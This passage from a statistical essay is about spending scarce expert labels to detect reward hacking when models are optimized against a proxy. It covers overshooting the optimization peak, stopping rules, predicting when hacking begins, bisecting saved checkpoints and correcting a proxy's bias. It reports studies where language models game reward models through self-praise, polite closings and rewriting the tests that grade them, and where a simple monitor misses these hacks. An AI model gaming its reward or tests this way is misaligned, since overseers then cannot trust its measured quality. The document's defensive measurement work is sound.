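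That is a poor result for 167 hours of physicians' time, at ten minutes a label. It happens because very different curves have similar gains on the way up. For example, a curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 peaks at d = 1.5, but its gain differs from the true curve's by only 0.025 at d = 0.52 and 0.031 at d = 1.25. A developer who labels only at those two points has to detect differences of about 3% of a label's standard deviation. At d = 2.5, the true curve's gain is 0 and the other curve's is 0.375.

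### Overshooting on purpose

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that returns to zero at twice the peak distance. If the developer guesses that the peak is at d0 and labels outputs at 2d0, the expected gain there is

R(2d0) = 2d0 (a − 2b·d0) = 4b·d0 (d* − d0).

Dividing the gain by 4b·d0 gives the signed distance from the guess, d0, to the peak. A negative value means that d0 is already past the peak.

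If the guess is right, putting all 1,000 labels at d = 2.5 gives a standard error of 0.016. Matching that precision without labelling past the peak would take 186 times as many labels. If labelling stops at 1.5 times the peak distance, the best split puts 47% of the labels at 0.41D and 53% at D, and it needs about 15 times as many labels as putting them all at d = 2.5. These ratios hold for any values of a, b and the noise, as long as the curve is a parabola.

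The saving is clearer for a yes-or-no question. Suppose a developer plans to deploy at d = 1.5, a little past the peak, and wants to know whether that is too far. Comparing the outputs at 1.5 with those at 1.25 means detecting a drop of 0.025, which takes nearly 20,000 labels at each level by the formula 12.4/D², where D is the size of the drop. At d = 3, where the expected gain is −0.6, 18 labels are enough to detect the loss four times out of five if the developer already knows the base model's average.

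The developer never needs to deploy the overshot system. With best-of-n, it is just a batch of outputs selected with a larger n and read only by reviewers. In training, the developer can save the candidate checkpoint and continue training a copy. Many of the overshot outputs will be hacks, so they are also useful for repairing the proxy. But a repaired proxy has a different curve, so the developer then needs new labels to find its peak.

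The extra precision has little value. Stopping at a distance δ from the peak lowers gold reward by b·δ², so an error of 0.22 loses about 0.02, or 3% of the gain at the peak. The benefit of overshooting is that it gives the same precision with far fewer labels. In this example, five or six labels at d = 2.5 locate the peak as precisely as 1,000 labels below it, provided that the developer knows b. If b is unknown, 25 labels at d = 1.25 and 25 at d = 2.5 locate the peak to within about 0.1 and also give a rough estimate of b.

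Besides labels, both plans require sampling. Each output at d = 2.5 is the winner among 1,400 draws, so six of them take 8,400 draws and as many proxy scores. The plan that stays below the peak needs about 6,000 draws for its 1,000 labels, so the two plans require similar amounts of sampling. A single pool can also serve several levels. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) drew 256 answers per prompt and computed the exact average result for every smaller n from the same pool.

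Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, so sampling at twice the peak distance becomes impractical when the peak comes late. If the peak is at best-of-100, it takes about five million draws per output. A developer in that position has to stop short of twice the peak distance and buy more labels instead.

### Equal spacing, one endpoint or two stages

All of these figures assume that the developer already knows roughly where the peak is, but the labels are meant to find it. Chaloner and Verdinelli call a plan built on a single best guess locally optimal, and they use the turning point of a quadratic to show its weakness. In their example, where the baseline is unknown, the locally optimal plan puts half the measurements at each of two levels where the curve has equal height. Two levels are too few to fit a quadratic with three unknown constants. Chaloner and Verdinelli note that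 choosing the levels in sequence should do better.

The table shows how precisely 1,000 labels locate the peak in the illustration under different plans.

| Plan | Where the labels go (values of d) | Standard error of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spacing up to the peak | 200 each at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 | 0.28 |
| Best split up to the peak | 604 at 0.52, 396 at 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Best split up to 1.5 times the peak | 467 at 0.78, 533 at 1.875 | 0.062 |
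| Equal spacing up to twice the peak | 200 each at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.032 |
| Half and half | 500 at 1.25, 500 at 2.5 | 0.022 |
| Endpoint only | 1,000 at 2.5 | 0.016 |
| Two stages | 100 at 1, 100 at 2, then 800 at twice the estimated peak | 0.017 to 0.031 |

Equal spacing over the full range needs four times as many labels as the endpoint plan for the same precision, but it lets us estimate both constants and see the whole curve.

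The endpoint plan is fragile because its estimate of the peak depends on the assumed value of b. Suppose the developer guesses that the peak is at d0 = 1, which is 20% too low, and puts all the labels at d = 2. The measured gain is about 0.4, so the developer correctly learns that the peak is further out. The corrected estimate is 1.25 if the developer uses the right value of b, 0.4, but 1.33 if they assume 0.3 and 1.20 if they assume 0.5. More labels at d = 2 would not narrow the gap between these estimates.

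The two-stage plan starts from the same wrong guess. The developer splits the first 200 labels between d = 1 and d = 2, estimates both constants, and finds the peak at 1.25 with a standard error of 0.11. The remaining 800 labels are then placed at twice that estimate. The final error is 0.017 if the first estimate is exact, 0.031 if it is one standard error too low, and 0.018 if it is one standard error too high. Equal spacing up to d = 2, a range set by the initial low guess, gives 0.069. Placing labels slightly too far out is therefore safer than not placing them far enough out, as long as the curve keeps its shape.

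The first guess may come from an earlier proxy for the same task, adjusted for the amount of training data using Aouad and colleagues' proposed rule. This guess is likely to be rougher for reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one training recipe can start hacking at different times, so its method for predicting when hacking begins treats the onset as a probability distribution.

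### The baseline costs labels too

The calculation so far has treated the base model's average gold reward as known, but estimating this baseline also takes labels. If the developer has labelled only 100 of the base model's outputs, the baseline has a standard error of 0.1. The error in the peak then rises from 0.016 to 0.052, and adding labels at d = 2.5 barely reduces it. With no existing baseline labels, the best plan splits the budget equally between the base model and the overshoot, as in Chaloner and Verdinelli's example. This plan needs four times as many labels as one with a known baseline to reach the same error. The developer has to label the baseline only once for each base model, because later experiments with other proxies can reuse those labels if the prompts and the labelling standard stay the same.

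### A reserve point for the shape

The savings from overshooting come entirely from the assumption that the curve is a parabola. Labels at only two levels cannot be used to test that assumption, because some parabola through the origin fits any two measured values exactly. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, note that the classical optimal plans for polynomials all have this defect. They instead fix in advance the share of measurements used to check the model, then place the rest optimally around them. To estimate the curvature of an ordinary quadratic with a 20% share for checking, they spread that share evenly over the range and put about 22% at each end and 37% in the middle. If the check rejects the model, they consider the data useless for estimating its constants.

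In the illustration, a developer could put 800 labels at d = 2.5, 100 at 1.25 and a reserve of 100 at 1.875. The standard error of the peak rises only from 0.016 to 0.018. Now suppose the true gain follows d(1 − 0.2d) up to d = 2, then suddenly drops to zero because the model has found a hack. The labels at 2.5 show no gain, and a parabola fitted to the two main levels peaks at 1.25, where the gain is 0.94. The developer would stop there and miss a gain of 1.2 just before the drop. The reserve labels prevent this mistake because they average about 1.17, which is 3.7 standard errors above the 0.70 that the parabola predicts at 1.875.

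A reserve of this size detects only large failures, because it would usually miss a discrepancy smaller than 0.35 at that level, which is more than half the gain at the peak. For example, if gold reward rises to 0.625 and then stays there, the parabola fitted at 1.25 and 2.5 puts the peak at 1.875 and predicts a gain of 0.70. The true gain there is 0.625, and 100 labels cannot distinguish the two. The error does not reduce average quality, because gold reward is the same at 1.875 as elsewhere on the plateau, but the developer would wrongly expect it to fall further on.

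Gold reward sometimes plateaus. Wang and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using the average of two reward models as gold. Proxy reward kept rising while gold reward levelled off. In one run, gold reward peaked at step 370 of 600 and did not decline significantly afterwards. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which limits how far the model can drift. With a plateau, a label at 2d0 shows a gain whatever d0 is, so the developer would always conclude that the peak lies further out.

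The true reward can also level off after falling, whereas a parabola would keep falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains an exactly computable model with only five possible outputs. As selection strengthens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the selected output becomes nearly always the one that the proxy overrates most. Labels taken far out on such a curve still have the right sign, since the reward is below the baseline, but the estimated distance to the peak is wrong. The KL divergence in this model is also limited, because the top-scoring output has a fixed probability under the base model. The usual formula in n therefore overstates d when there are few possible answers, as in multiple-choice tasks.

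For reinforcement learning, Gao's other formula, d(a − b log d), requires a larger overshoot because it reaches zero at e times the peak distance. The sign test still works at that point. In the earlier example with a peak at 55 nats, however, that point is at about 400 nats, further than the most heavily optimised Reddit summariser went, and few developers would trust a formula that far out. A developer who used the parabola by mistake would label at 2d* ≈ 14.8, or 218 nats, find the gain still clearly positive, and overestimate the distance to the peak.

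### Sudden jumps

A smooth formula cannot predict an abrupt change. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed abruptly, mostly as the network grew larger. One proxy replaced commuting time with average speed. Small networks let the controlled car merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway could keep their speed. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every such case. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that their own formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

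Language models now show such jumps during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of outputs that passed the gold check peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share that passed the proxy rose to 0.86. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had already had supervised fine-tuning began reinforcement learning with almost no hacking but learned to exploit the proxy within 100 steps. Two of them reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during training. The onset time depends partly on the proxy's flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in the reward and found widely different onset times.

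A label beyond the jump shows that something went wrong but not where, and fitting a curve through it gives a false answer. It is better to search between a checkpoint known to be good and one known to be bad, labelling the midpoint and repeating on the half that contains the drop. The drop is large, so a developer needs only about 17 labels per checkpoint to tell a pass rate of 0.49 from one of 0.12. With 64 saved checkpoints between the two ends, six halvings find the drop with about 100 labels. This works if quality falls once and stays down. If it recovers and falls again, the search will find one of the drops, but not necessarily the earliest.

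## When to label during training

A smooth curve can suggest how far from the base model to sample, but a developer watching a training run also has to decide at which steps to collect gold labels. The developer can label at regular intervals and stop the run when quality falls, wait to label until a signal that is easier to measure changes, or save checkpoints and search them afterwards.

### Stopping after two falls

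*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested the first option. It is designed for a cloud platform where many customers train models on shared processors, so a run that continues past its peak wastes capacity others are waiting for. When the trusted evaluation score falls k times in a row, the platform ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint. The paper sets k to 2.

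The test was a simulation whose main workload had 200 jobs. Of these, 80% used RLHF (reinforcement learning against a reward model), and the rest used lighter kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the trusted score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it kept rising, with some noise. The training loss, the quantity the training algorithm minimises, levelled off at about the same time in both groups. The platform evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of its training, without information about which group the run belonged to.

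| Rule | Stopped runs that were hacking (precision) | Hacking runs that the rule stopped (recall) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two falls in the trusted score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at a fixed point (50% or 65%) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the false alarms as a share of the healthy RLHF runs. On that basis, the fixed-point rule's rate would be 100%, because it stops every RLHF run. The reported 64.5% fits a calculation that also counts the lighter jobs, which the rule never stops. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the two-fall rule's rate would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

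The rule saved less computing than one could expect from these figures, cutting the share of processor time spent training after a run's peak from 34.5% to 26.9%. It acts late because it needs two evaluations after the peak. A run that peaks at 60% of its training has its first fall at 75% and its second at 90%, so stopping then saves only the last tenth of the run.

This also explains the results when Zhang and colleagues varied k. At k = 1, the rule stopped 127 runs, although only about 92 were hacking, so at least 35 healthy runs ended because of one low score. At k = 3 it stopped 57 runs, and at k = 4 only two, because a run that peaks in its second half has too few evaluations left to fall four times. Evaluating more often helped much more than changing k. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, compared with 9.9% at the standard 15% and 0.7% at 30%.

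The simulation treats an evaluation as a few minutes of processor time, so checking three times as often adds little computing time, but if physicians provide the gold labels for each evaluation, it triples the hours they must work.

### What the noise costs in labels

Zhang and colleagues also varied the random error in each trusted score, which can be converted into a number of labels. If each label is a pass or a fail and about half the outputs pass, the pass rate estimated from n labels has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so a standard error of s requires 0.25/s² labels.

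| Standard error of each score | Binary labels per evaluation | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 278 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The headline results lie between the first two rows. To match them, a developer would need between 278 and 2,500 labels at each evaluation. With six evaluations and ten minutes per label, a single run would need between 280 and 2,500 hours of expert time. With 100 labels per evaluation, the run needs 100 hours, and the rule misses one hacking run in nine.

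All of this comes from simulated curves. Zhang and colleagues modelled the hacking runs on the results of Gao and colleagues, and assumed that errors were independent between evaluations and that every healthy run improved until the end. They say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

The assumption about healthy runs matters most, because real runs often level off, as Wang and colleagues found when they trained with a KL penalty. If quality is flat and the errors are independent, any order of three successive scores is equally likely, so scores fall twice in a row one time in six. The two-fall rule would therefore stop a completely flat run about half the time over six evaluations and 97% of the time over twenty. Buying more labels does not help, because the rule depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the falls.

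Stopping a flat run does little harm if the developer keeps a good checkpoint, but the developer may wrongly conclude that the model has started hacking. Requiring a minimum fall before raising an alarm prevents this mistake. With 100 labels at each of two checkpoints, the one-sided 5% test used earlier raises an alarm when the measured fall reaches 0.116, and it detects a true fall of about 0.18 80% of the time.

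### When hacking starts in real runs

The simulated runs all peaked in the same fifth of training, but real onsets vary much more. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured them in CHERRL, a training environment with a known bias planted in the LLM judging. One judge scores each answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a particular feature, such as a sentence in which the model praises its own answer. Training maximises the sum, and the first judge's score serves as the gold reward.

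The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with four planted biases for each, giving eight settings. They counted hacking as established once the average bonus had passed a threshold and the feature had become common enough among the top-scoring answers. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations, used the most frequent onset as the reference, and also reported the earliest and latest.

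| Task | Planted bias | Reference onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 68 to 79 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91 to 95 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115 to 161 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 301 | 301 to 443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460 to 466 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478 to 492 |
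| Instructions | Polite or reassuring closing | none | |
| Health questions | Particular format | none | |

Gold labels at step 60 would have revealed no reward hacking in any of the eight settings, and labels at step 300 would have revealed it in only three. The model never hacked in two settings, and the researchers suspect this was because it produced the rewarded feature too rarely to learn its value. It might have learned to hack in a longer run.

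Self-praise on the health questions took over within a few steps, so its onset is well defined. The format bias spread slowly, and its onset moves by 142 steps depending on the thresholds. A developer who buys labels to locate such a slow onset precisely will get an answer that depends on how onset is defined.

The researchers compared how often each rewarded feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps, and this roughly predicted the order in which the features took hold. Features that were more common in successful answers took hold early, probably because ordinary training was already making them more common. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and it took hold last. But this comparison covers only six runs, and it requires knowing which feature to count, in which case a developer would remove the bias instead.

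### Finding the onset from the training logs

The same paper tested whether an LLM agent could find the onset of hacking without that knowledge. The agent read the training logs, which contained the step, the prompt, the answer, the task's grading rubric and the overall proxy score. It had no access to the normal judge's separate score or the bonus. It used tools to read samples, count patterns and run its own analysis code, then reported its estimate of the step at which hacking began.

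The better of the two versions found an onset in all six hacking runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Four of its six answers fell inside the threshold range, and the other two were five and six steps too early. Its largest error, 82 steps, was on the slow format bias, though that answer was still inside the range. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also noticed the hacking every time, but dated its onset less accurately. One put the start of the self-praise on health questions at step 158, about 300 steps too early.

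A simpler monitor did much worse. It read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six runs, and giving it the proxy scores as well did not help. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, but almost no answers had one at step 50 and most did at step 150, which is the evidence of hacking.

The agent also needed enough tool calls to make such comparisons. When the researchers limited its calls severely, it tended to report an onset near the end of the run, where the hack was obvious. With more calls, its estimates generally moved back towards the true onset, although not steadily. On the health questions with planted words, some intermediate limits produced estimates that were too early. In one trace from development, an agent with a different underlying model inspected little besides the first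 and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631, when the true onset was at step 116. In a successful trace on the same run, an agent sampled the whole run, found the stretch where the pattern was rising, read closely within it, and reported step 115.

The agent cost about five cents per run, far less than a ten-minute review by a physician. However, the researchers tested it only on runs that contained hacks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The planted hacks also left visible traces in the wording or layout of the answers, whereas an invented blood pressure reading looks real until someone checks the conversation.

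### Predicting the onset before the run

*SimHack* tries to predict the onset of hacking before training starts, using records of 325 runs on programming problems. In most of these runs, a grading flaw let the model pass by writing its own tests. The study defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

For each training problem, the simulator represents a model only by the probabilities that its answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. These rules include how much rewarding a hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others. Because the draws are random, repeated simulations give a range of onset times.

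The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median onset of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes the simulator had not seen. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. One recipe contributes zero error to both averages, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold, in which case the study records the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

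Even a developer who has already trained the same recipe five times has only a rough idea of when a sixth run will start hacking. The hacking rate before training doesn't reliably predict this either, because in some cases a model that hacked more at the start took much longer to be dominated by hacking. A developer therefore can't work out when to check again by labelling many of the base model's outputs. Hacking also started earlier when the recipe sampled more answers per problem, and when it began with the easy problems, compared with many other orderings.

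The most useful figure for planning labels is a cautious estimate of when hacking starts, the step by which only a fifth of runs have begun hacking. *SimHack* predicted this step about as well as the five real runs did, using less compute. Its ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for each run of the larger model.

The method needs an automatic test that marks every answer in the reference runs as a hack or not. A developer with such a test can already measure that hack without gold labels. If only a physician can recognise the hack, the developer has nothing to fit the simulator to. The developer could then use the predicted onset of an easily detected hack to guess when the hidden ones might appear, but no experiment has tested whether the two are related.

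### Buying labels when a cheap signal changes

A developer can use these signals to decide when to collect gold labels, even if the signals can't replace the labels. Suppose the developer has 1,200 labels for a 600-step run and a pass rate of about one half. Labelling every 50 steps gives 12 evaluations of 100 labels, and a comparison between any two of them usually detects a fall of 0.18. Six evaluations of 200 labels reduce the detectable fall to 0.12, but the developer then has to choose the six points well.

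A team could use the first batch on the base model and the second at the predicted cautious step. The next two could wait until the log-reading agent reports a change. One batch should go to the final checkpoint regardless of the signals, because a hack that neither signal detects would otherwise go unlabelled. The remaining batch is a reserve. Each batch should label a random sample of outputs, so that the signals affect only the timing.

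When the agent reports an onset, the developer should usually label a somewhat later checkpoint. At the onset in CHERRL, the rewarded feature may have reached only 15 to 30% of the top-scoring answers, so average quality has barely moved. In five of the six hacking runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Continuing training for those steps takes some extra compute but makes the damage much easier to measure.

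Labels on the last checkpoint are useful because hacking often persists once it has taken over. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended a set of coding runs from 400 to 800 steps and found almost the same hacking rate and performance at both points. If hacking persists, these labels detect it regardless of when it began, and the developer can then search the saved checkpoints for its onset.

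### Bisecting the saved checkpoints

Suppose there are 64 saved checkpoints, and earlier labels showed a pass rate of 0.50 at the start and 0.35 at the end. As in the earlier example, a binary search can find where the fall happened in six rounds. This fall is much smaller than the earlier drop from 0.49 to 0.12, so each round needs more labels. With 1,200 labels available, the developer can use 200 per round.

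Each round's pass rate has a standard error of about 0.035. The midpoint between the two levels is 0.425, which is 0.075 from either, or just over two standard errors. A round's pass rate therefore falls on the wrong side of the midpoint less than 2% of the time, and all six fall on the correct side about 91% of the time.

Dividing the same number of labels evenly among the 64 checkpoints gives about 19 each, with a standard error of 0.115. A developer who judged each checkpoint only on its own labels would misclassify about a quarter of the checkpoints. Fitting a single sudden drop to all 64 results is better because it uses evidence from neighbouring checkpoints. This finds the exact checkpoint only about 40% of the time, but it is usually within a few checkpoints. The even spread has the advantage of covering the whole run, and all the labelling can happen at the same time, while bisection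 has to wait for the results of each round. At ten minutes a label, 200 labels take ten reviewers more than three hours, so six rounds of bisection take about 20 working hours.

Programmers use the same search to find which change broke a program, and the tests they use can be unreliable too. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, studied the general problem as a row of coins, each at least as likely to come up heads as the one before. The task is to find where the chance of heads crosses a target τ, to within ε. For a long row, the number of flips required is close to

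2τ(1 − τ)/ε² × ln(number of coins).

With τ = 0.425, ε = 0.075 and 64 checkpoints, the formula gives about 360 labels, less than a third of the 1,200. Their method saves labels by never settling a round for certain. It flips one coin at a time, updates the probability that the crossing lies in each place, and next flips the coin at the point that divides that probability in half. The formula leaves out terms that are significant for short rows, and in their tests the method beat simple repetition from about 1,000 coins upwards. A developer with 64 checkpoints can get part of the benefit by labelling in batches of 50 and ending a round early when the answer is clear.

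Both versions assume that quality changes in only one direction. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, describe coding runs in which it didn't. They let two small models rewrite the tests that graded them. In many early answers, the models tried this and failed, because their wrong answers didn't pass the rewritten tests either. The models then went back to attempting the problems, earned little reward, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. After that, hacking dominated the run. The pattern appeared in both models, each trained with five random seeds.

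If the middle checkpoint of such a run falls in the quiet period, the search discards everything before it, including the first round of attempts, and reports the later onset. A developer who then returns to a checkpoint from before the reported onset may choose one that is already prone to hacking. As a partial safeguard, the developer can set aside 200 labels and use 25 on each of eight checkpoints scattered through the discarded stretches. If a tenth of the outputs at one of these checkpoints are hacks that a reviewer can recognise, 25 labels have a 93% chance of including at least one.

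### The best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

Developers often label many checkpoints to keep the best one. The highest measured score is likely to be partly luck, so it overstates that checkpoint's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints of identical quality, and the developer measures each with 100 labels, for a standard error of 0.05. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint looks about 0.09 better than it is. If the base model is known to have the same quality, the developer would see a gain of nine points where none exists. A stopping rule that keeps the best checkpoint has the same problem. On a flat run with six such evaluations, the best score is too high by about 0.06.

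If the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement when the candidates' errors are independent:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. In the example, if true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, then σ would be 0.071 and h² would be one half. The winner would lead the average by 0.13, and half of that lead would be real.

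Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the gain from choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy in 75 runs of ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the best accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points better on the half used to pick it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. Increasing the number of questions used for picking from 32 to about 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on unseen questions by 0.32 points, but it still did not clearly beat the last checkpoint.

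The checkpoints in those runs were all of similar quality. In an overoptimised run, the last checkpoint may be much worse than an earlier one, so careful selection can help more. The bias remains and is larger with fewer labels. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training models on one or a few GPUs, describes an evaluation whose ranking of the models changed when it was extended from 36 questions to 500. With 36 pass-or-fail labels, a pass rate near one half has a standard error of 0.083.

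Reusing the same questions adds to the problem. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a model rewrote its own instructions and kept each new version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded the accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions in the set, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. A developer who restarts training several times with different settings and uses one set of labelled prompts to choose between the results is running a similar loop by hand.

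The remedy is to confirm the winner with labels that weren't used to choose it. In the loops, scoring both the original and the final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. With a budget of 2,000 labels, a developer could use 60 on each of 20 checkpoints and save 800 to compare the winner with the base model, 400 for each. The difference would then have a standard error of 0.035. These 800 labels should come from new prompts, since a checkpoint can also win because it happens to suit the prompts it was judged on.

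If no labels are left, the alternative is a statistical correction. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides one that gives a valid margin of error for the winning checkpoint and adapts to the strength of the selection bias. It works even when the candidates' scores are correlated, as they will be if the checkpoints come from one run and answer the same prompts. The correction adds no new information about the checkpoint, so if the corrected interval still includes the base model's quality, the developer has to buy more labels or accept that the gain is unproven.

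## Which outputs to label at one checkpoint

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer can sample thousands of outputs from it, score them all with the proxy, and send a few hundred to reviewers. The simplest plan is to label a random few hundred and average the results, but this ignores the thousands of proxy scores. Statisticians have methods for using those scores without inheriting the proxy's bias, and for choosing which outputs to label to make the estimate more precise. These methods work best when the developer knows roughly where the proxy makes mistakes. Reward hacking is a difficult case because it puts the mistakes among the outputs that the proxy scores highest.

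### Correcting the proxy's average

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, provide the basic method. Let f(x) be the proxy's score for output x and y its gold label. For each output, the developer sets a probability p(x), and a random number generator decides with that probability whether a reviewer will label it. The estimate of mean gold reward is the average, over all the outputs, of

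f(x) + (y − f(x)) · L / p(x),

where L is 1 for a labelled output and 0 for an unlabelled one. An unlabelled output therefore contributes its proxy score. A labelled output also contributes the proxy's error, divided by p(x) so that it stands in for similar outputs that nobody labelled.

Suppose the proxy scores an output 0.9, its gold label would be 0.4, and p, its probability of being labelled, is 0.1. Nine times out of ten, nobody labels the output and it contributes 0.9. One time in ten, it contributes 0.9 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.1. On average it contributes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−4.1) = 0.4, the gold label. The same calculation works for every output, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is. The developer has to know p(x), so reviewers can't just pick whatever looks interesting, and p(x) must be above zero wherever the proxy could be wrong.

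A poor proxy does make the estimate less precise. With n outputs, its variance is

(1/n) · ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f(x))² · (1/p(x) − 1) ] ).

Suppose a developer has 10,000 outputs and 500 labels, and half the outputs would pass the gold check. The average of 500 random labels has a standard error of 0.022. Suppose the proxy also gives a pass or a fail, and is wrong on a tenth of the outputs. Labelling each output with probability p = 0.05 and applying the correction then reduces the standard error to 0.0147. Without the proxy, the developer would need about 1,160 labels to match this.

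### Labelling where the proxy errs

The choice of p affects the variance only through the average of (y − f)²/p. For a fixed expected number of labels, the variance is lowest when p(x) is proportional to the proxy's typical error on outputs like x, meaning the square root of its expected squared error. Suppose that in the example the proxy is wrong on 2% of an easy half of the outputs and 18% of a hard half. The typical errors are 0.14 and 0.42, so the best labelling rates are 2.5% for the easy outputs and 7.5% for the hard ones. The standard error falls to 0.0132, equivalent to about 1,430 plain labels. Using the proxy is equivalent to 660 extra labels, and targeting its errors adds the equivalent of another 270.

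The developer has to estimate the expected errors. If the proxy gives a probability that an output is good, a common choice is to treat scores near 0.5 as uncertain and scores near 0 or 1 as reliable. Another is to train a second model to predict the proxy's errors from past labels.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on survey, census and protein data. To estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, it needed over 85% fewer responses than a plain random sample for the same precision. It needed around 25% fewer than a method that also used the predictions but chose people at random. On the census data, the saving over this second method was more than 60%.

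Targeting doesn't reliably help, however. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the public code for a version that considers data points one at a time and, by default, gives equal weight to the uncertainty signal and uniform sampling. Ignoring the uncertainty signal produced intervals that were as narrow as the default or slightly narrower on the election survey and three other datasets.

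The predictor in the formula can be the proxy that the model trained against or a separate predictor that the developer trains on the gold labels as they arrive. The estimate remains unbiased if the developer uses each label to correct the current predictor's score before using that label to update the predictor. When Zrnic and Candès started with a predictor trained on ten examples, updating it after every 100 responses reduced the number of responses needed by 30 to 35% compared with uniform sampling and no updates.

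### How many labels to buy per proxy score

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, extend the method to budgets that must pay for both kinds of judgement. If a cheap score costs c and a gold label costs C, the best constant share of outputs to label is

√( (c/C) · MSE / (Var(y) − MSE) ),

where MSE is the proxy's mean squared error against the gold label. If a judge's score costs five cents and a physician's ten minutes cost $25, the cost ratio is 0.002. With a variance of 0.25 and an MSE of 0.1, the physician should review about one note in 27. If the MSE rises to 0.2, the share rises to one in 11. When the MSE is almost as large as the variance, the formula no longer applies, and it is best to ignore the proxy and label every output sampled.

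An overoptimised model can reach that point. If nearly all its outputs score close to 1 but only half pass the gold check, the proxy's MSE is about 0.5, twice the variance of the labels. A proxy that saved many labels on the base model's outputs can therefore be useless for measuring the trained model, so the developer has to estimate the proxy's error again at later checkpoints.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a targeted version, which labels outputs in proportion to their expected error and always labels those above some level of uncertainty. In one test, they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The gold label was the majority verdict of ten ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was Gemma-3 4B, a small model fine-tuned on other comparisons. To estimate the win rate with a typical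 error of 0.05, the targeted version needed about 40% of the budget that gold labels alone would need. On a subset containing only the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the cheap rater, it needed about 50%.

Most of the saving came simply from using the cheap rater. Targeting improved fairly little on labelling at the best constant rate, both on the full set of comparisons and on a question-answering task with human labels. Targeting based on the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, which suggests that the rater's own estimates of its uncertainty limited the gains.

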